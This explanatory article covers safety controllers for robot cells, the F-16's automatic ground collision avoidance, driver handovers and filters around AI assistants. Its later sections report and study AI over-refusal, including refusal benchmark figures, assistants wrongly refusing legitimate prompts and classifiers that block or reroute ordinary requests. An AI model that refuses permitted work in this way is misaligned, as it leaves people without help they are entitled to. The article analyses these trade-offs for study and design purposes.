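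The choice of what to optimise had a large effect on safety. In a model with three hazards, a search for the highest productivity gave an 80% chance, averaged over the hazardous states, of returning to safety without an accident, but zero chance from the worst state. When the search scored only the controller's own actions, the chance was 100% from every hazardous state. The first search did worse because it let productive actions by the robot or the worker compete with the controller's reaction to the hazard.

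*Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) removed this competition. The controller now gets a turn after every action by the worker or a machine, and the worker's remaining choices are random. The search can no longer select favourable worker behaviour, but it still does not guard against the worst case. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest that modelling the problem as a game might give a more nuanced picture of the people in the cell and allow higher productivity.

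### How much safety and how much output

Gleirscher and colleagues compared the cell with and without a synthesised controller, again starting from its hazardous states:

| | Worst state | Average over states | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| With safety controller | 63% | 97% | 100% |

The figures are probabilities of avoiding an accident until the cell is safe again. On average, the controller reduces the accident probability from 13% to 3%. In the worst state, the probability is 37% with or without the controller, so a worker who often ends up in that state benefits little from it. The average gives every state equal weight, however often the cell enters it, so a factory can't use it to estimate how many accidents to expect.

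For productivity, they used the earlier form of the model and compared different responses to the two main hazards. The scores have no natural unit:

| Worker at the bench with the robot | Worker inside the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Limit force | Monitor speed and separation | 51.42 | 68 |
| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

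Stopping every time reduces the cell's output by 42% compared with running it without any protection. The most productive controller reduces it by only 20%. Limiting force at the bench instead of stopping adds 7.69 units of output and 9 units of risk. Replacing the stop inside the cell as well adds another 6.67 units of output, but 59 units of risk. A manager who cares about the workers would probably make the first change and think hard about the second.

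Engineers assigned the risk scores by hand to actions in hazardous situations. The scores are useful mainly for comparing controllers, so a risk of zero in the first row does not mean that accidents are impossible.

The researchers then ran the controller in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of the cell, because the pandemic had closed the laboratory. In 100 tests with varied timing, a simulated worker reached across the bench and later walked to the welder. The controller detected and handled every hazard.

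The engineers also tested a case outside the model. While one worker reached across the bench, a second walked into the cell. The controller responded to the first but gave no warning to the second, who was standing next to an active welder. Because the model included only one worker, who could not be in both places at once, the engineers had specified that the two hazards could not occur together. They could correct this by removing that exclusion. But a rule based on the distance to the nearest person would have protected the second worker even if no one had anticipated the case.

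### Where the 20% comes from

The probability that a worker enters against the rules is 20% in the YAP model and 10% in the other two papers. None of these figures comes from watching workers. Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from the factory and had to make "best guesses". The later paper argues that exact numbers matter less than knowing which activities or modes are more dangerous than others. That is reasonable for deciding whether a stop is safer than slow movement, but it doesn't help with a requirement such as "an accident probability below one in a million", which depends directly on the numbers.

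The guarantee also has limits that no probability captures. In their guidance for engineers in *Verification of deciding requirements*, Gleirscher and Calinescu assume that the sensors work dependably, that the machines obey the controller promptly, and that there is "no outrageous or miraculous operator behaviour". They take unexpected behaviour to mean that the worker departs from the expected course *at random*.

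If a robot stops or sounds an alarm every few minutes, workers have a reason to ignore the alarm or find a way around the sensor, so their behaviour is not random. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, newly requires the risk assessment to include reasonably foreseeable misuse. The YAP model uses the same 20% figure for mistakes and deliberate misuse. That figure does not depend on the controller's nuisance score, so if a search finds a safer but more irritating controller, workers in the model obey it just as well.

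Suppose that entry is forbidden on 1,000 occasions. If the worker goes in anyway 20% of the time, the range finder misses 10 of the 200 entries. If a stricter controller annoyed the worker enough to raise the rate to 30%, the range finder would miss 15 of 300. The controller could respond more cautiously to the 285 detected entries, but it could do nothing about the other 15.

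## Pilots and drivers: when the machine takes or returns control

The F-16's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot just before the aircraft would hit the ground and returns it once the danger has passed. A pilot tired of needless takeovers can switch the system off, which is easier than working around a safety sensor in a factory. Its designers therefore had to make *nuisance interventions*, takeovers in situations that were not dangerous, extremely rare. A partly automated car can work the other way round, driving until it can no longer guarantee safety and then alerting the driver to take over. In both cases the designer has to choose when to transfer control.

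### Why a warning was not enough

In a *controlled flight into terrain*, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because they are disoriented or have passed out in a tight turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

Earlier systems mostly gave warnings. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons why these did not solve the problem: frequent false alarms made pilots trust the warnings less, unconscious pilots could not respond, and conscious pilots might misread a warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

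*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 case in which every warning failed. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up. The instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

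### Preventing collisions comes third

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a briefing by the NASA manager of the project, ranks the design criteria:

1. Do no harm. The system may manoeuvre only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Safety synthesis normally puts safety first. *GCAS Introduction*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration's VAIL Project, explains why a ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) reverses that priority. Pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. Needless pull-ups can also create a new danger by distracting or disorienting the pilot.

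The order means that Auto GCAS deliberately does not prevent some crashes. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it must not act during landing or refuelling, at low speed, at a high angle of attack, or when a subsystem has failed. A pilot who misjudges a landing and hits the ground short of the runway gets no help, since every landing involves descending towards the ground. The system also stays inactive if it cannot confirm the aircraft's attitude. If a faulty sensor reported an inverted aircraft as upright, the automatic pull-up would fly it into the ground.

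The developers set a high target for the crashes the system does cover. Lyons and colleagues report that they aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past flights into terrain.

### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS uses a digital terrain map and needs no additional sensors. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* reports that engineers had to shrink the map files by a factor of 2,000 to 8,000. In flight, the system repeats three steps:

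1. It scans the terrain ahead and keeps only the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb.
3. It compares this path with the profile, allowing for errors in both. If waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground, the autopilot takes over and flies the recovery.

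How soon this happens depends on the dive. Suppose an F-16 dives towards flat ground at 400 knots (206 m/s) with its wings already level. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5-g pull, which leaves roughly 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. If the speed stays constant, the aircraft loses about

h = v² · (1 − cos γ) / (4g)

of height before it stops descending, where v is its speed and γ the angle of the dive.

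| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost per second of waiting | Time left at 300 m above the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 16 m | 36 m | 7.9 s |
| 30° | 145 m | 103 m | 1.5 s |
| 60° | 540 m | 178 m | none, already too late |

An alarm at a fixed height of 300 m would annoy the pilot in the shallow dive and come too late in the steep one. Skoog's team therefore measured safety margins in seconds of *available reaction time*, the time left before it is too late to recover.

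In a safety game, the last moment to intervene is the edge of the attractor, computed for one fixed recovery manoeuvre. If its predictions were exact, Auto GCAS could wait until that edge without reducing safety. It would protect every pilot who left it on, whatever they did with the controls, and would restrict them as little as possible.

Safety and freedom conflict because the predictions contain errors. If the map might be wrong by 50 m, the system has to act about half a second earlier in the 30° dive and 1.4 seconds earlier in the 10° dive. The designers therefore needed to find out how much earlier a recovery could begin before pilots objected.

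### How early is too early?

Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and started a recovery themselves when they reached the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues describe how the developers used these runs to find the earliest point at which pilots would no longer call a recovery a nuisance. The time between that point and the last possible moment to recover is the *nuisance budget*, and every allowance for error has to fit inside it. If the budget were 1.5 seconds, a 50 m map error in the shallow dive would use up almost all of it.

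Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was both late and forceful. A gentle climb would have to begin earlier, when the pilot might still be flying low on purpose. The same timing criterion applied to all aircraft once the calculation included how sharply each could turn.

The tests were themselves dangerous, so the crews reduced the margin gradually. They began with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, then went to 3, 2 and 1.5, and stopped earlier if they reached their comfort limit.

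Test crews also looked for needless interventions on other flights. *F-16 Reference* reports that a team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights in 1998, partly to find tactical missions that the system might impede. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reports that a later programme completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. On the programme's last flight, the crew flew low over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada to check for unwarranted pull-ups.

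Because Auto GCAS acts late, it also does not need to check whether the pilot is conscious. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), it manoeuvres only after the point at which a human pilot would have done so. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground has normally pulled up by then, so the lack of a response is evidence that something is wrong, which it would not be if the system acted earlier.

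### Fifty false alarms for every real one

Because most low flying is harmless, even a fairly accurate trigger can produce mainly false alarms. Suppose that one low pass in 1,000 is dangerous, and compare an early trigger with a late one over 100,000 passes. The late trigger misses 2% of the dangerous passes because it leaves less room for error:

| | Early trigger | Late trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless passes on which it fires | 5% | 0.1% |
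| False alarms on 99,900 harmless passes | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Crashes prevented on 100 dangerous passes | 100 | 98 |
| False alarms per real one | about 50 | about 1 |

When the aircraft pulls up, the chance that the pilot was in real danger is 2% with the early trigger and about 50% with the late one.

The early trigger prevents two more crashes than the late one, but only if pilots leave it on. If they switch it off on more than 2% of the dangerous passes, it prevents fewer. At 10%, it prevents 90 crashes, while the late trigger prevents 98. Ranking collision prevention third can therefore save more lives than ranking it second.

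These rates are invented, and danger is probably much rarer in practice. If only one low pass in 100,000 were dangerous, even the late trigger would fire falsely about 100 times for every real emergency. False alarms would be as rare as real emergencies only if the false-alarm rate were about as low as the rate of danger. A test would need about 3,000 harmless low passes without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. This figure comes from the same formula as for cars that predict other drivers.

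### The aircraft and pilots saved

The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS in its F-16s in the autumn of 2014. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. That total already exceeds an earlier projection of nine pilots and 11 aircraft saved over the F-16's remaining service life.

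The latest figure comes from the manufacturer, which was announcing a sale, but it is close to the Air Force Research Laboratory's earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It is also more convincing because the system acts seconds before impact, when the pilot probably would have crashed without it. If the system acted half a minute before, most of the pilots counted would have recovered by themselves. The count does not give a success rate, though, because it leaves out any aircraft that hit the ground with the system fitted.

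The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. The pilots also liked the familiar recovery manoeuvre and two arrows on the head-up display that move towards each other as a takeover approaches. The test pilots had seen the system work many times, so pilots in ordinary squadrons may not share their trust.

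Pilots can also trust the system too much. The arrows show how close the aircraft is to a takeover, and a pilot could use them to fly lower than before. Lyons and colleagues point out that the design assumes pilots will fly as they did without the system. If they start relying on it in combat, they will make more dangerous passes and more often reach situations the system cannot handle.

### Calling the driver in time

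Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, study a machine that returns control to the driver. They take a task that no controller can guarantee to complete whatever the other cars do, and build a controller that drives the car while the others behave acceptably and calls on the driver to take over when they don't.

The idea follows a 2013 description by the US road-safety regulator of cars that drive themselves in certain conditions and expect the driver to be available for "occasional control, but with sufficiently comfortable transition time". Li and colleagues turn this into four requirements, where T is the number of time steps the driver needs to respond:

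(i) The car decides whether to call the driver from what has already happened, not from predictions.

(ii) It calls the driver as little as possible, counting both the chance that a failure would really follow and the effort of driving.

(iii) It gives notice at least T steps before any unsafe state.

(iv) It drives correctly until it gives notice, and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

If no controller can guarantee the task, the other cars have a strategy, called the *counterstrategy*, that defeats every controller. The algorithm represents this strategy as a graph. Each node is a traffic situation, and each edge is a move by the other cars followed by the controlled car's response. At some nodes, the controlled car has no permitted response. Other nodes lie on loops where the other cars can keep it from its goal forever. The algorithm shrinks each loop to a single failure node, so every path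 through the graph ends.

It then looks for edges to cut so that no path leads from the start to a failure. To leave the driver enough time, it considers only edges that begin at least T steps before a failure. Each cut edge becomes an assumption of the form "in this situation, the other cars do not make this move next". The car's controller needs to work only while these assumptions hold. A separate monitor calls the driver when one of the excluded moves occurs.

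To choose among possible cuts, the algorithm gives an edge that leads directly into a failure a cost of 1. Every other edge costs

penalty · (steps to the nearest failure) / (number of moves open to the other cars)

An early handover has a higher weight because the driver has to drive for longer. The division is based on the assumption that the other cars' possible moves are all equally likely. A standard minimum-cut method then finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight.

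Suppose the penalty is 0.2, the other cars always have two moves, and the algorithm can prevent a failure by cutting either one edge four steps before it or three edges two steps before it. The single edge adds 0.4 to the total the algorithm minimises, while the three later edges add 0.2 each, or 0.6 together. The algorithm therefore calls the driver early, although in many of those cases the traffic might never have made any of the three later moves.

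The total also ignores how often the car gets into each situation. A move that would trigger a handover every morning can add as much to the total as one that would trigger a handover once a year. "As little as possible" therefore refers to a weighted list of conditions. To account for how often drivers are called, a manufacturer would need to weight the edges by traffic data.

### Losing sight of the car ahead

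In the example, car A has to follow car B on a two-lane road divided into squares. A can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. A third car, C, can move up to two squares at a time, while B can move only one. If C overtakes A and pulls in between them, A loses sight of B and fails its task, and no controller for A can rule this out.

At the start, B is directly ahead of A, and C is behind in the other lane. With T = 1, the algorithm finds three moves that should trigger a handover: C advances two squares while B stays, C advances two squares while B moves ahead, or C advances one square while B stays. If none of these happens, A can follow B without the driver.

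The notice is only one step long, and the paper does not give its length in seconds. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the driver and the task. If a step lasted one second, the slower drivers would need T = 3. But from the start, C can move in a single step to a position from which it can force the failure, so even with T = 2 the algorithm would have no solution there, and the driver would have to be in control from the beginning.

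The driver may have no way to succeed either. In the formal model, the driver has the same information and actions as the automatic controller, so a counterstrategy that defeats every controller also defeats the driver. Handing over can help only because of things outside the model. A person may see further than the sensors, understand another driver's gesture, or decide that losing sight of B does not matter much. The guarantee covers the car's behaviour only up to the handover.

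Li and colleagues nevertheless prefer this to a system that overrides the driver, which they consider unsafe because engineers cannot fully model the environment. Their objection is weaker for Auto GCAS, because mountains do not move, the map shows where they are, and climbing is nearly always the right response. In traffic, by contrast, the car behind may be too close for an automatic emergency stop.

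### A driver learned from a simulation

Li and colleagues describe the driver with a single number, T. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025), a study from the German Aerospace Center and the University of Oldenburg, instead models how the driver behaves. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems.) The driver model comes from ACT-R, a program that psychologists use to simulate how people perceive, decide and act in cycles of about 50 milliseconds.

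The simulated driver follows another car in a single lane and watches the *time headway*, the gap divided by the driver's own speed. Its acceleration changes by

k₁ · (change in headway) + k₂ · (headway − desired headway) · (time elapsed)

so it speeds up when the gap is growing or already too long. The full simulation is too complicated for a synthesis tool, so a learning algorithm reduces it to a small table. The algorithm feeds sequences of headways into the simulation and records the responses. If two histories lead to the same responses in every continuation it has tried, it treats them as one state. It then tests the result on random sequences and adds states wherever the predictions fail.

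Hajnorouzi and colleagues choose this method because recordings of real drivers may not contain the rare actions that matter most for safety, while a learning algorithm can create unusual situations. With four levels of headway, the algorithm produced a model with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level.

The synthesis tool UPPAAL then searched for a controller that works with this driver, a car ahead whose speed varies, and errors in the headway sensor. The controller has three modes:

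| Mode | When | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | no hazard | leaves the driver's acceleration unchanged |
| Advisory | low risk | gives a hint, so that the driver checks the headway again |
| Intervention | high risk | overrides the driver and brakes |

If no controller exists, the engineer can make the driver model more detailed or give the automation more actions, such as stronger braking. If a controller exists but fails in the full simulation, the engineer feeds the failed runs back into the learning algorithm and repeats the process. The process may never settle, so the engineer has to decide when to stop.

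In the case study, UPPAAL found a controller on the first attempt. It keeps the follower behind the leader until the follower reaches its destination. (The formula would also accept a car that never arrives, like the parcel robot that waits forever, but in the simulated runs the car kept moving.)

In a seven-row extract from one run, the controller forces the car to brake three times. In one of these rows, the cars are 15 units apart, but the measured headway is zero. An earlier row with the same gap shows a headway of 2, so a sensor error may have caused a nuisance intervention. The paper does not explain why the applied acceleration differs from the driver's choice in two rows where the controller takes no action.

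The learned driver responds in exactly one way to each history of headways, so the worst case covers the sensor errors but only one simulated person. A driver who ignored the hint would not fit the model, although the forced braking would still limit the danger because it does not depend on what the driver wants. Hajnorouzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the controller can observe the driver's mental state, which a real car could at best infer from signs such as gaze. They added the timing by hand, had not yet applied the refinement loop, and tested no real drivers.

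An engineer whose synthesis fails has a reason to refine the driver model until the behaviour that caused the failure disappears. This is legitimate if the original model merged situations that the simulation distinguishes. But if the simulation is wrong about how people behave, refining the model to match it more closely will produce a controller with a safety proof, and neither the proof nor a test against the same simulation will reveal the error.

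### A human who has to be ready

An automatic takeover can come later than a handover because it does not have to wait for a person. The tightest F-16 test runs left 1.5 seconds of available reaction time, which many drivers would need just to react. At 30 m/s, a car travels 30 to 75 metres during the reaction times that Li and colleagues cite. A handover has to come at least that much earlier, when fewer of the situations that look dangerous will turn out to be dangerous. The early trigger in the low-flying example has the same problem.

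The F-16 pilot was flying the aircraft until the takeover and has to do nothing during it, whereas the driver may have been reading and has to understand the traffic and act within T steps. If 95% of drivers manage this, five in every 100 will respond too late when the danger is real, however carefully the algorithm times the handover. A larger T reduces that number but causes more needless calls. The model keeps T the same even after the hundredth needless call, when real drivers may have stopped paying attention.

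Late takeover is safer when the machine has a reliable last resort, because it works even if the person is unconscious or inattentive. Early handover makes more sense when the machine has no such action and the person may see a way out that is missing from the machine's model. A car can also combine the two by calling the driver early and braking late if the driver does not respond, as the German controller does with its hint. More false alarms are then acceptable in the early signal, as long as it requires little of the driver. For example, an F-16 pilot who is flying low on purpose can watch the arrows on the display close in and carry on.

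## AI assistants: guarding against every possible user

F-16 pilots are trained professionals, and the designers of Auto GCAS could test it with people much like its eventual users. An AI assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks described in ordinary language, may be used by almost anyone. The same question may come from a child, a nurse or somebody planning a crime, and the assistant usually has no way to identify who is asking.

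*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats a conversation with an AI assistant as a safety game in which the assistant is the controller and the user is the operator. In its example, a child whose parents are out asks how to make popcorn. The assistant suggests taking a bowl, and the child later puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Each sentence of the advice looks harmless, so a check for harmful text would probably let it through.

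### Popcorn as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac separate a user's values, which the assistant should serve as well as it can, from the user's needs, which it must never violate. A state is unsafe if it violates a need, for example if the user is injured or financially ruined. The assistant can learn about needs from designers' rules, common sense, what the user says (about an allergy, for instance) and how the user behaves.

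The assistant cannot see the kitchen or read the child's mind, so the game is played on the assistant's *information state* z, an internal summary of the conversation and anything else it has observed. Each information state leaves open whether the bowl is glass or metal and whether the child knows that metal sparks.

A *predictive action bound* lists what the user might do in each information state. A designer can include every possible action or exclude some, such as knowingly doing something harmful. Excluding actions is like assuming a limit on how hard the car ahead may brake, and it makes the guarantee a bounded worst case. The bound is part of the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the designer promises safety. An age limit narrows that domain, but some children may still use the assistant.

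Let ℓ(z) be the distance from failure, negative once a need has been violated. The *safety value function* is

V(z) = max over assistant strategies of min over permitted user strategies of min over times t of ℓ(zₜ)

This is the smallest margin the assistant can guarantee for the whole conversation. If it is negative, some permitted user can bring about a failure whatever the assistant replies. As with the parcel robot, an algorithm can work backwards one turn at a time:

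V(z) = max over replies of min over permitted user actions of min{ℓ(z), E[V(z′)]}

where z′ is the next information state. A *virtual adversary* chooses the user's action. With a margin of +1 for safe popcorn and −1 for a fire, the first reply might have these values:

| Reply | Child who heeds warnings | Child who may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| "Use a bowl" | −1 | −1 |
| "Use a microwave-safe bowl, not a metal one" | +1 | −1 |
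| Refuse to help | −1 | −1 |

Refusing fails even if the child is obedient, because the child may go ahead without knowing about metal. If the child may do anything, no reply is safe, just as no car can be guaranteed to avoid a pedestrian who jumps in front of it. The designer therefore has to rule out some of the child's possible behaviour for the game to have a solution.

The E in the formula averages over what the assistant might observe next, so the calculation is only partly worst-case. If the next observation leads with equal probability to a value of +3 or −1, the average is +1 and the reply counts as safe, although it fails half the time. To guarantee safety for every observation, the formula would have to take the minimum over observations too, instead of the average.

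### A filter around the assistant

An assistant that considered only V would be of little use. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that if avoiding failure were enough, "we could simply not turn it on". They propose a *safety filter*, which works like the shield for cars. A *monitor* checks whether a *fallback policy* designed only to avoid failure could still keep the conversation safe after a proposed reply. If not, the filter replaces the reply.

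They prove that if the conversation starts in a state the monitor correctly judges safe, it never reaches a failure state, no matter which assistant is inside the filter or what a permitted user does. The guarantee holds for any fallback, but the filter has to intervene more often with a poor one.

Ideally the filter waits until the last possible moment to intervene, as Auto GCAS does. In the popcorn example, the assistant could mention metal in its second message if the child reads it before starting the microwave. If the bound allows the child to leave the conversation early, the warning has to be in the first message.

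Bajcsy and Fisac proposed all this in 2024 but did not build a filter. Their only trial was a few exchanges in which ChatGPT recognised the danger of a metal bowl and found risks in the popcorn conversation. The theorem defines failure by what the assistant infers, so it still holds if the child burns a hand and the assistant never learns of it. Bajcsy and Fisac expect filters built from learned components to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

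### What researchers have built since

Bajcsy and Fisac later helped to build such a filter. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, ReGuard, on simulated outcomes instead of labelled text, to detect danger and suggest a way out. In one test, ReGuard used a written description of the scene to steer a simulated car past obstacles. It reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, reached the goal in 40%.

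ReGuard was also much less restrictive. It rejected 1% of the actions after which the best possible recovery could still have kept the car safe, while GPT-5 rejected 94%. However, ReGuard detected only 56% of the actions that led to a failure, because it overestimated its own ability to recover.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that stopped the run when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, whereas a real car would keep moving if its guardrail did not steer. The guardrail also didn't increase the number of cars that reached the goal.

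In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model:

| Simulated driver | Failures without ReGuard | Failures with ReGuard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only advice that seems urgent | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to persuade the driver. Its value function learned from simulated people and does not include an adversarial user, so these results do not guarantee anything about other people.

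*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) keeps the worst-case approach but applies it to the text the model generates. The method treats text generation as a dynamical system, predicts unsafe continuations several words ahead, and changes the model's internal state as little as possible to avoid them. It does not account for what the reader does with the answer.

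Formal guarantees are easier to obtain for a robot's movement than for an assistant's text. The filter in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes where a small wheeled robot under a language model's control could be over the next few steps, and uses this to guarantee that the robot avoids collisions. Nobody has a comparable way to compute everything a person might do after reading a sentence.

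### One answer for everyone who asks

The child in the popcorn example means no harm, so a warning is enough. A warning does not stop somebody who wants to hurt others, and a bound on user behaviour that excludes knowingly harmful actions does not cover this person. If the bound includes such people, the assistant has to refuse every question whose answer could help them hurt others, whoever asks.

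Suppose someone asks how a toxin damages cells. Most people who ask this are probably students or medical staff, but if everyone uses the same words, the assistant has to treat them all alike. Refusing them all is the equivalent of "never enter the cell" for the worker beside the parcel robot. Researchers call the refusal of a legitimate request an *over-refusal* or *false refusal*, which is the assistant's version of a nuisance intervention.

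### Measuring wrongful refusals

Developers measure refusals with a set of harmful prompts, which the assistant should decline or redirect, and a set of sensitive but legitimate prompts, which it should answer. They need both sets because an assistant that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports such a test, with single prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran it on the bare model and on its consumer site, where standing instructions precede every conversation:

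| Model | Setting | Legitimate prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | bare | 0% | 94.67% |
| Fable 5.1 | consumer site | 0.34% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | bare | 0.09% | 96.34% |
| Opus 5 | consumer site | 0.47% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | bare | 0.59% | 96.67% |
| Sonnet 5 | consumer site | 1.54% | 99.20% |

For Fable 5.1, the instructions prevent 486 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful prompts and add 34 refusals per 10,000 legitimate ones. If legitimate prompts of this kind outnumber harmful ones by 1,000 to 1, the instructions cause about 70 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer they prevent.

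These figures come from tests of the model alone, so they leave out interventions by the *classifiers*, separate programs that screen conversations and block some of them. When Anthropic released the previous model, Fable 5, in June 2026, The Decoder reported that its classifiers left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. Up to one session in twenty could therefore involve an intervention, justified or not.

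The choice of prompts matters just as much. On the biology research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign tier and 100% of the borderline tier, so it hardly distinguished borderline requests from harmless ones. The benign figure comes from 12 prompts with five trials each, so it is weak evidence about biology questions in general. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate across all the prompts rose from 0.6% with the original wording to 86.7% under another framing.

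An average can also hide who gets refused. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested older open models on ordinary tasks paired with descriptions of people from different social groups. Qwen1.5-32B wrongly refused 17.3% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, but only 0.15% of requests to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Later Llama and Qwen models refused less often, while Gemma 2 refused more often than its predecessors.

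OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not report how often Astra refuses legitimate requests, although OpenAI expects the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

### Between an answer and a refusal

An assistant can often give the harmless part of an answer and withhold the rest. In Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 helped with legitimate messaging but declined to plan the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look independent.

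Partial answers can also reveal too much. Most of the gap between the bare Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful prompts came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose and then described how to make an injection safer. The graders marked down many such answers for procedural detail, even ones that discouraged drug use. A health worker might well prefer these answers to a refusal, so the measured harm depends partly on the grader's view of harm reduction. Anthropic did not compare them with plain refusals, so these examples do not show which approach does less harm overall.

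Another option is to let a weaker model answer. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead on most interfaces. The older model's role is similar to that of Bajcsy and Fisac's fallback policy. Because the classifiers triggered throughout the cyber tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. A security engineer whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a worse one.

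These switches can be far too frequent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85%, especially on everyday questions such as what a lab result means. If the update did not reduce protection, at most about 15% of the earlier switches were necessary.

### Stricter limits for worse harms

An assistant can tolerate more risk of misuse when the possible harm is small. Suppose a legitimate user gains B from an answer, a misuser does additional harm H with it, and a fraction p of the people who ask are misusers. Refusing is better on average if

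p · H > (1 − p) · B, that is, if p > B/(B + H)

If H is 100 times B, the assistant should refuse when more than about one asker in 100 is a misuser. If H is a billion times B, the limit is about one in a billion, and no developer could show that the true share of misusers is lower. The average-case rule then refuses everybody, just as the worst-case rule does. H counts only the harm that the answer adds, so it is small for facts that any textbook contains.

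Developers use broadly similar reasoning to decide which activities to allow, though they do not publish calculations of this kind. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. Its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often an attacker's technique. They also block the development of *exploits*, programs that use a vulnerability to break in.

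Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in false positives in cybersecurity. The reduction comes partly from better recognition and partly from a rule change that permits searches in source code. In Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, the new classifiers still flagged nearly every example. They also interrupt legitimate work more often than Opus 5's classifiers do, because Anthropic chose a wider margin for the more capable model.

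OpenAI also varies the limit by account. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

### Narrowing the set of users

With *vetted access*, the developer checks people or organisations in advance and gives those who pass more freedom. This limits which users the guarantee has to cover, whereas the engineer at the assembly bench limited which actions the worker could take.

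Anthropic applied this to a single model in its September 2026 release. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has looser ones and only vetted users can access it directly. Anthropic planned separate verification programmes for life scientists and security workers. It also sells a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers benefit from the model's abilities without being able to ask it for anything they like.

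OpenAI restricts the cyber capabilities of the public version of GPT-6 Astra. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, this version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but does not create exploits. A small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme once it is confident in the safeguards. The programme's access rules cover OpenAI customers who do authorised defensive work on systems they own or have permission to test.

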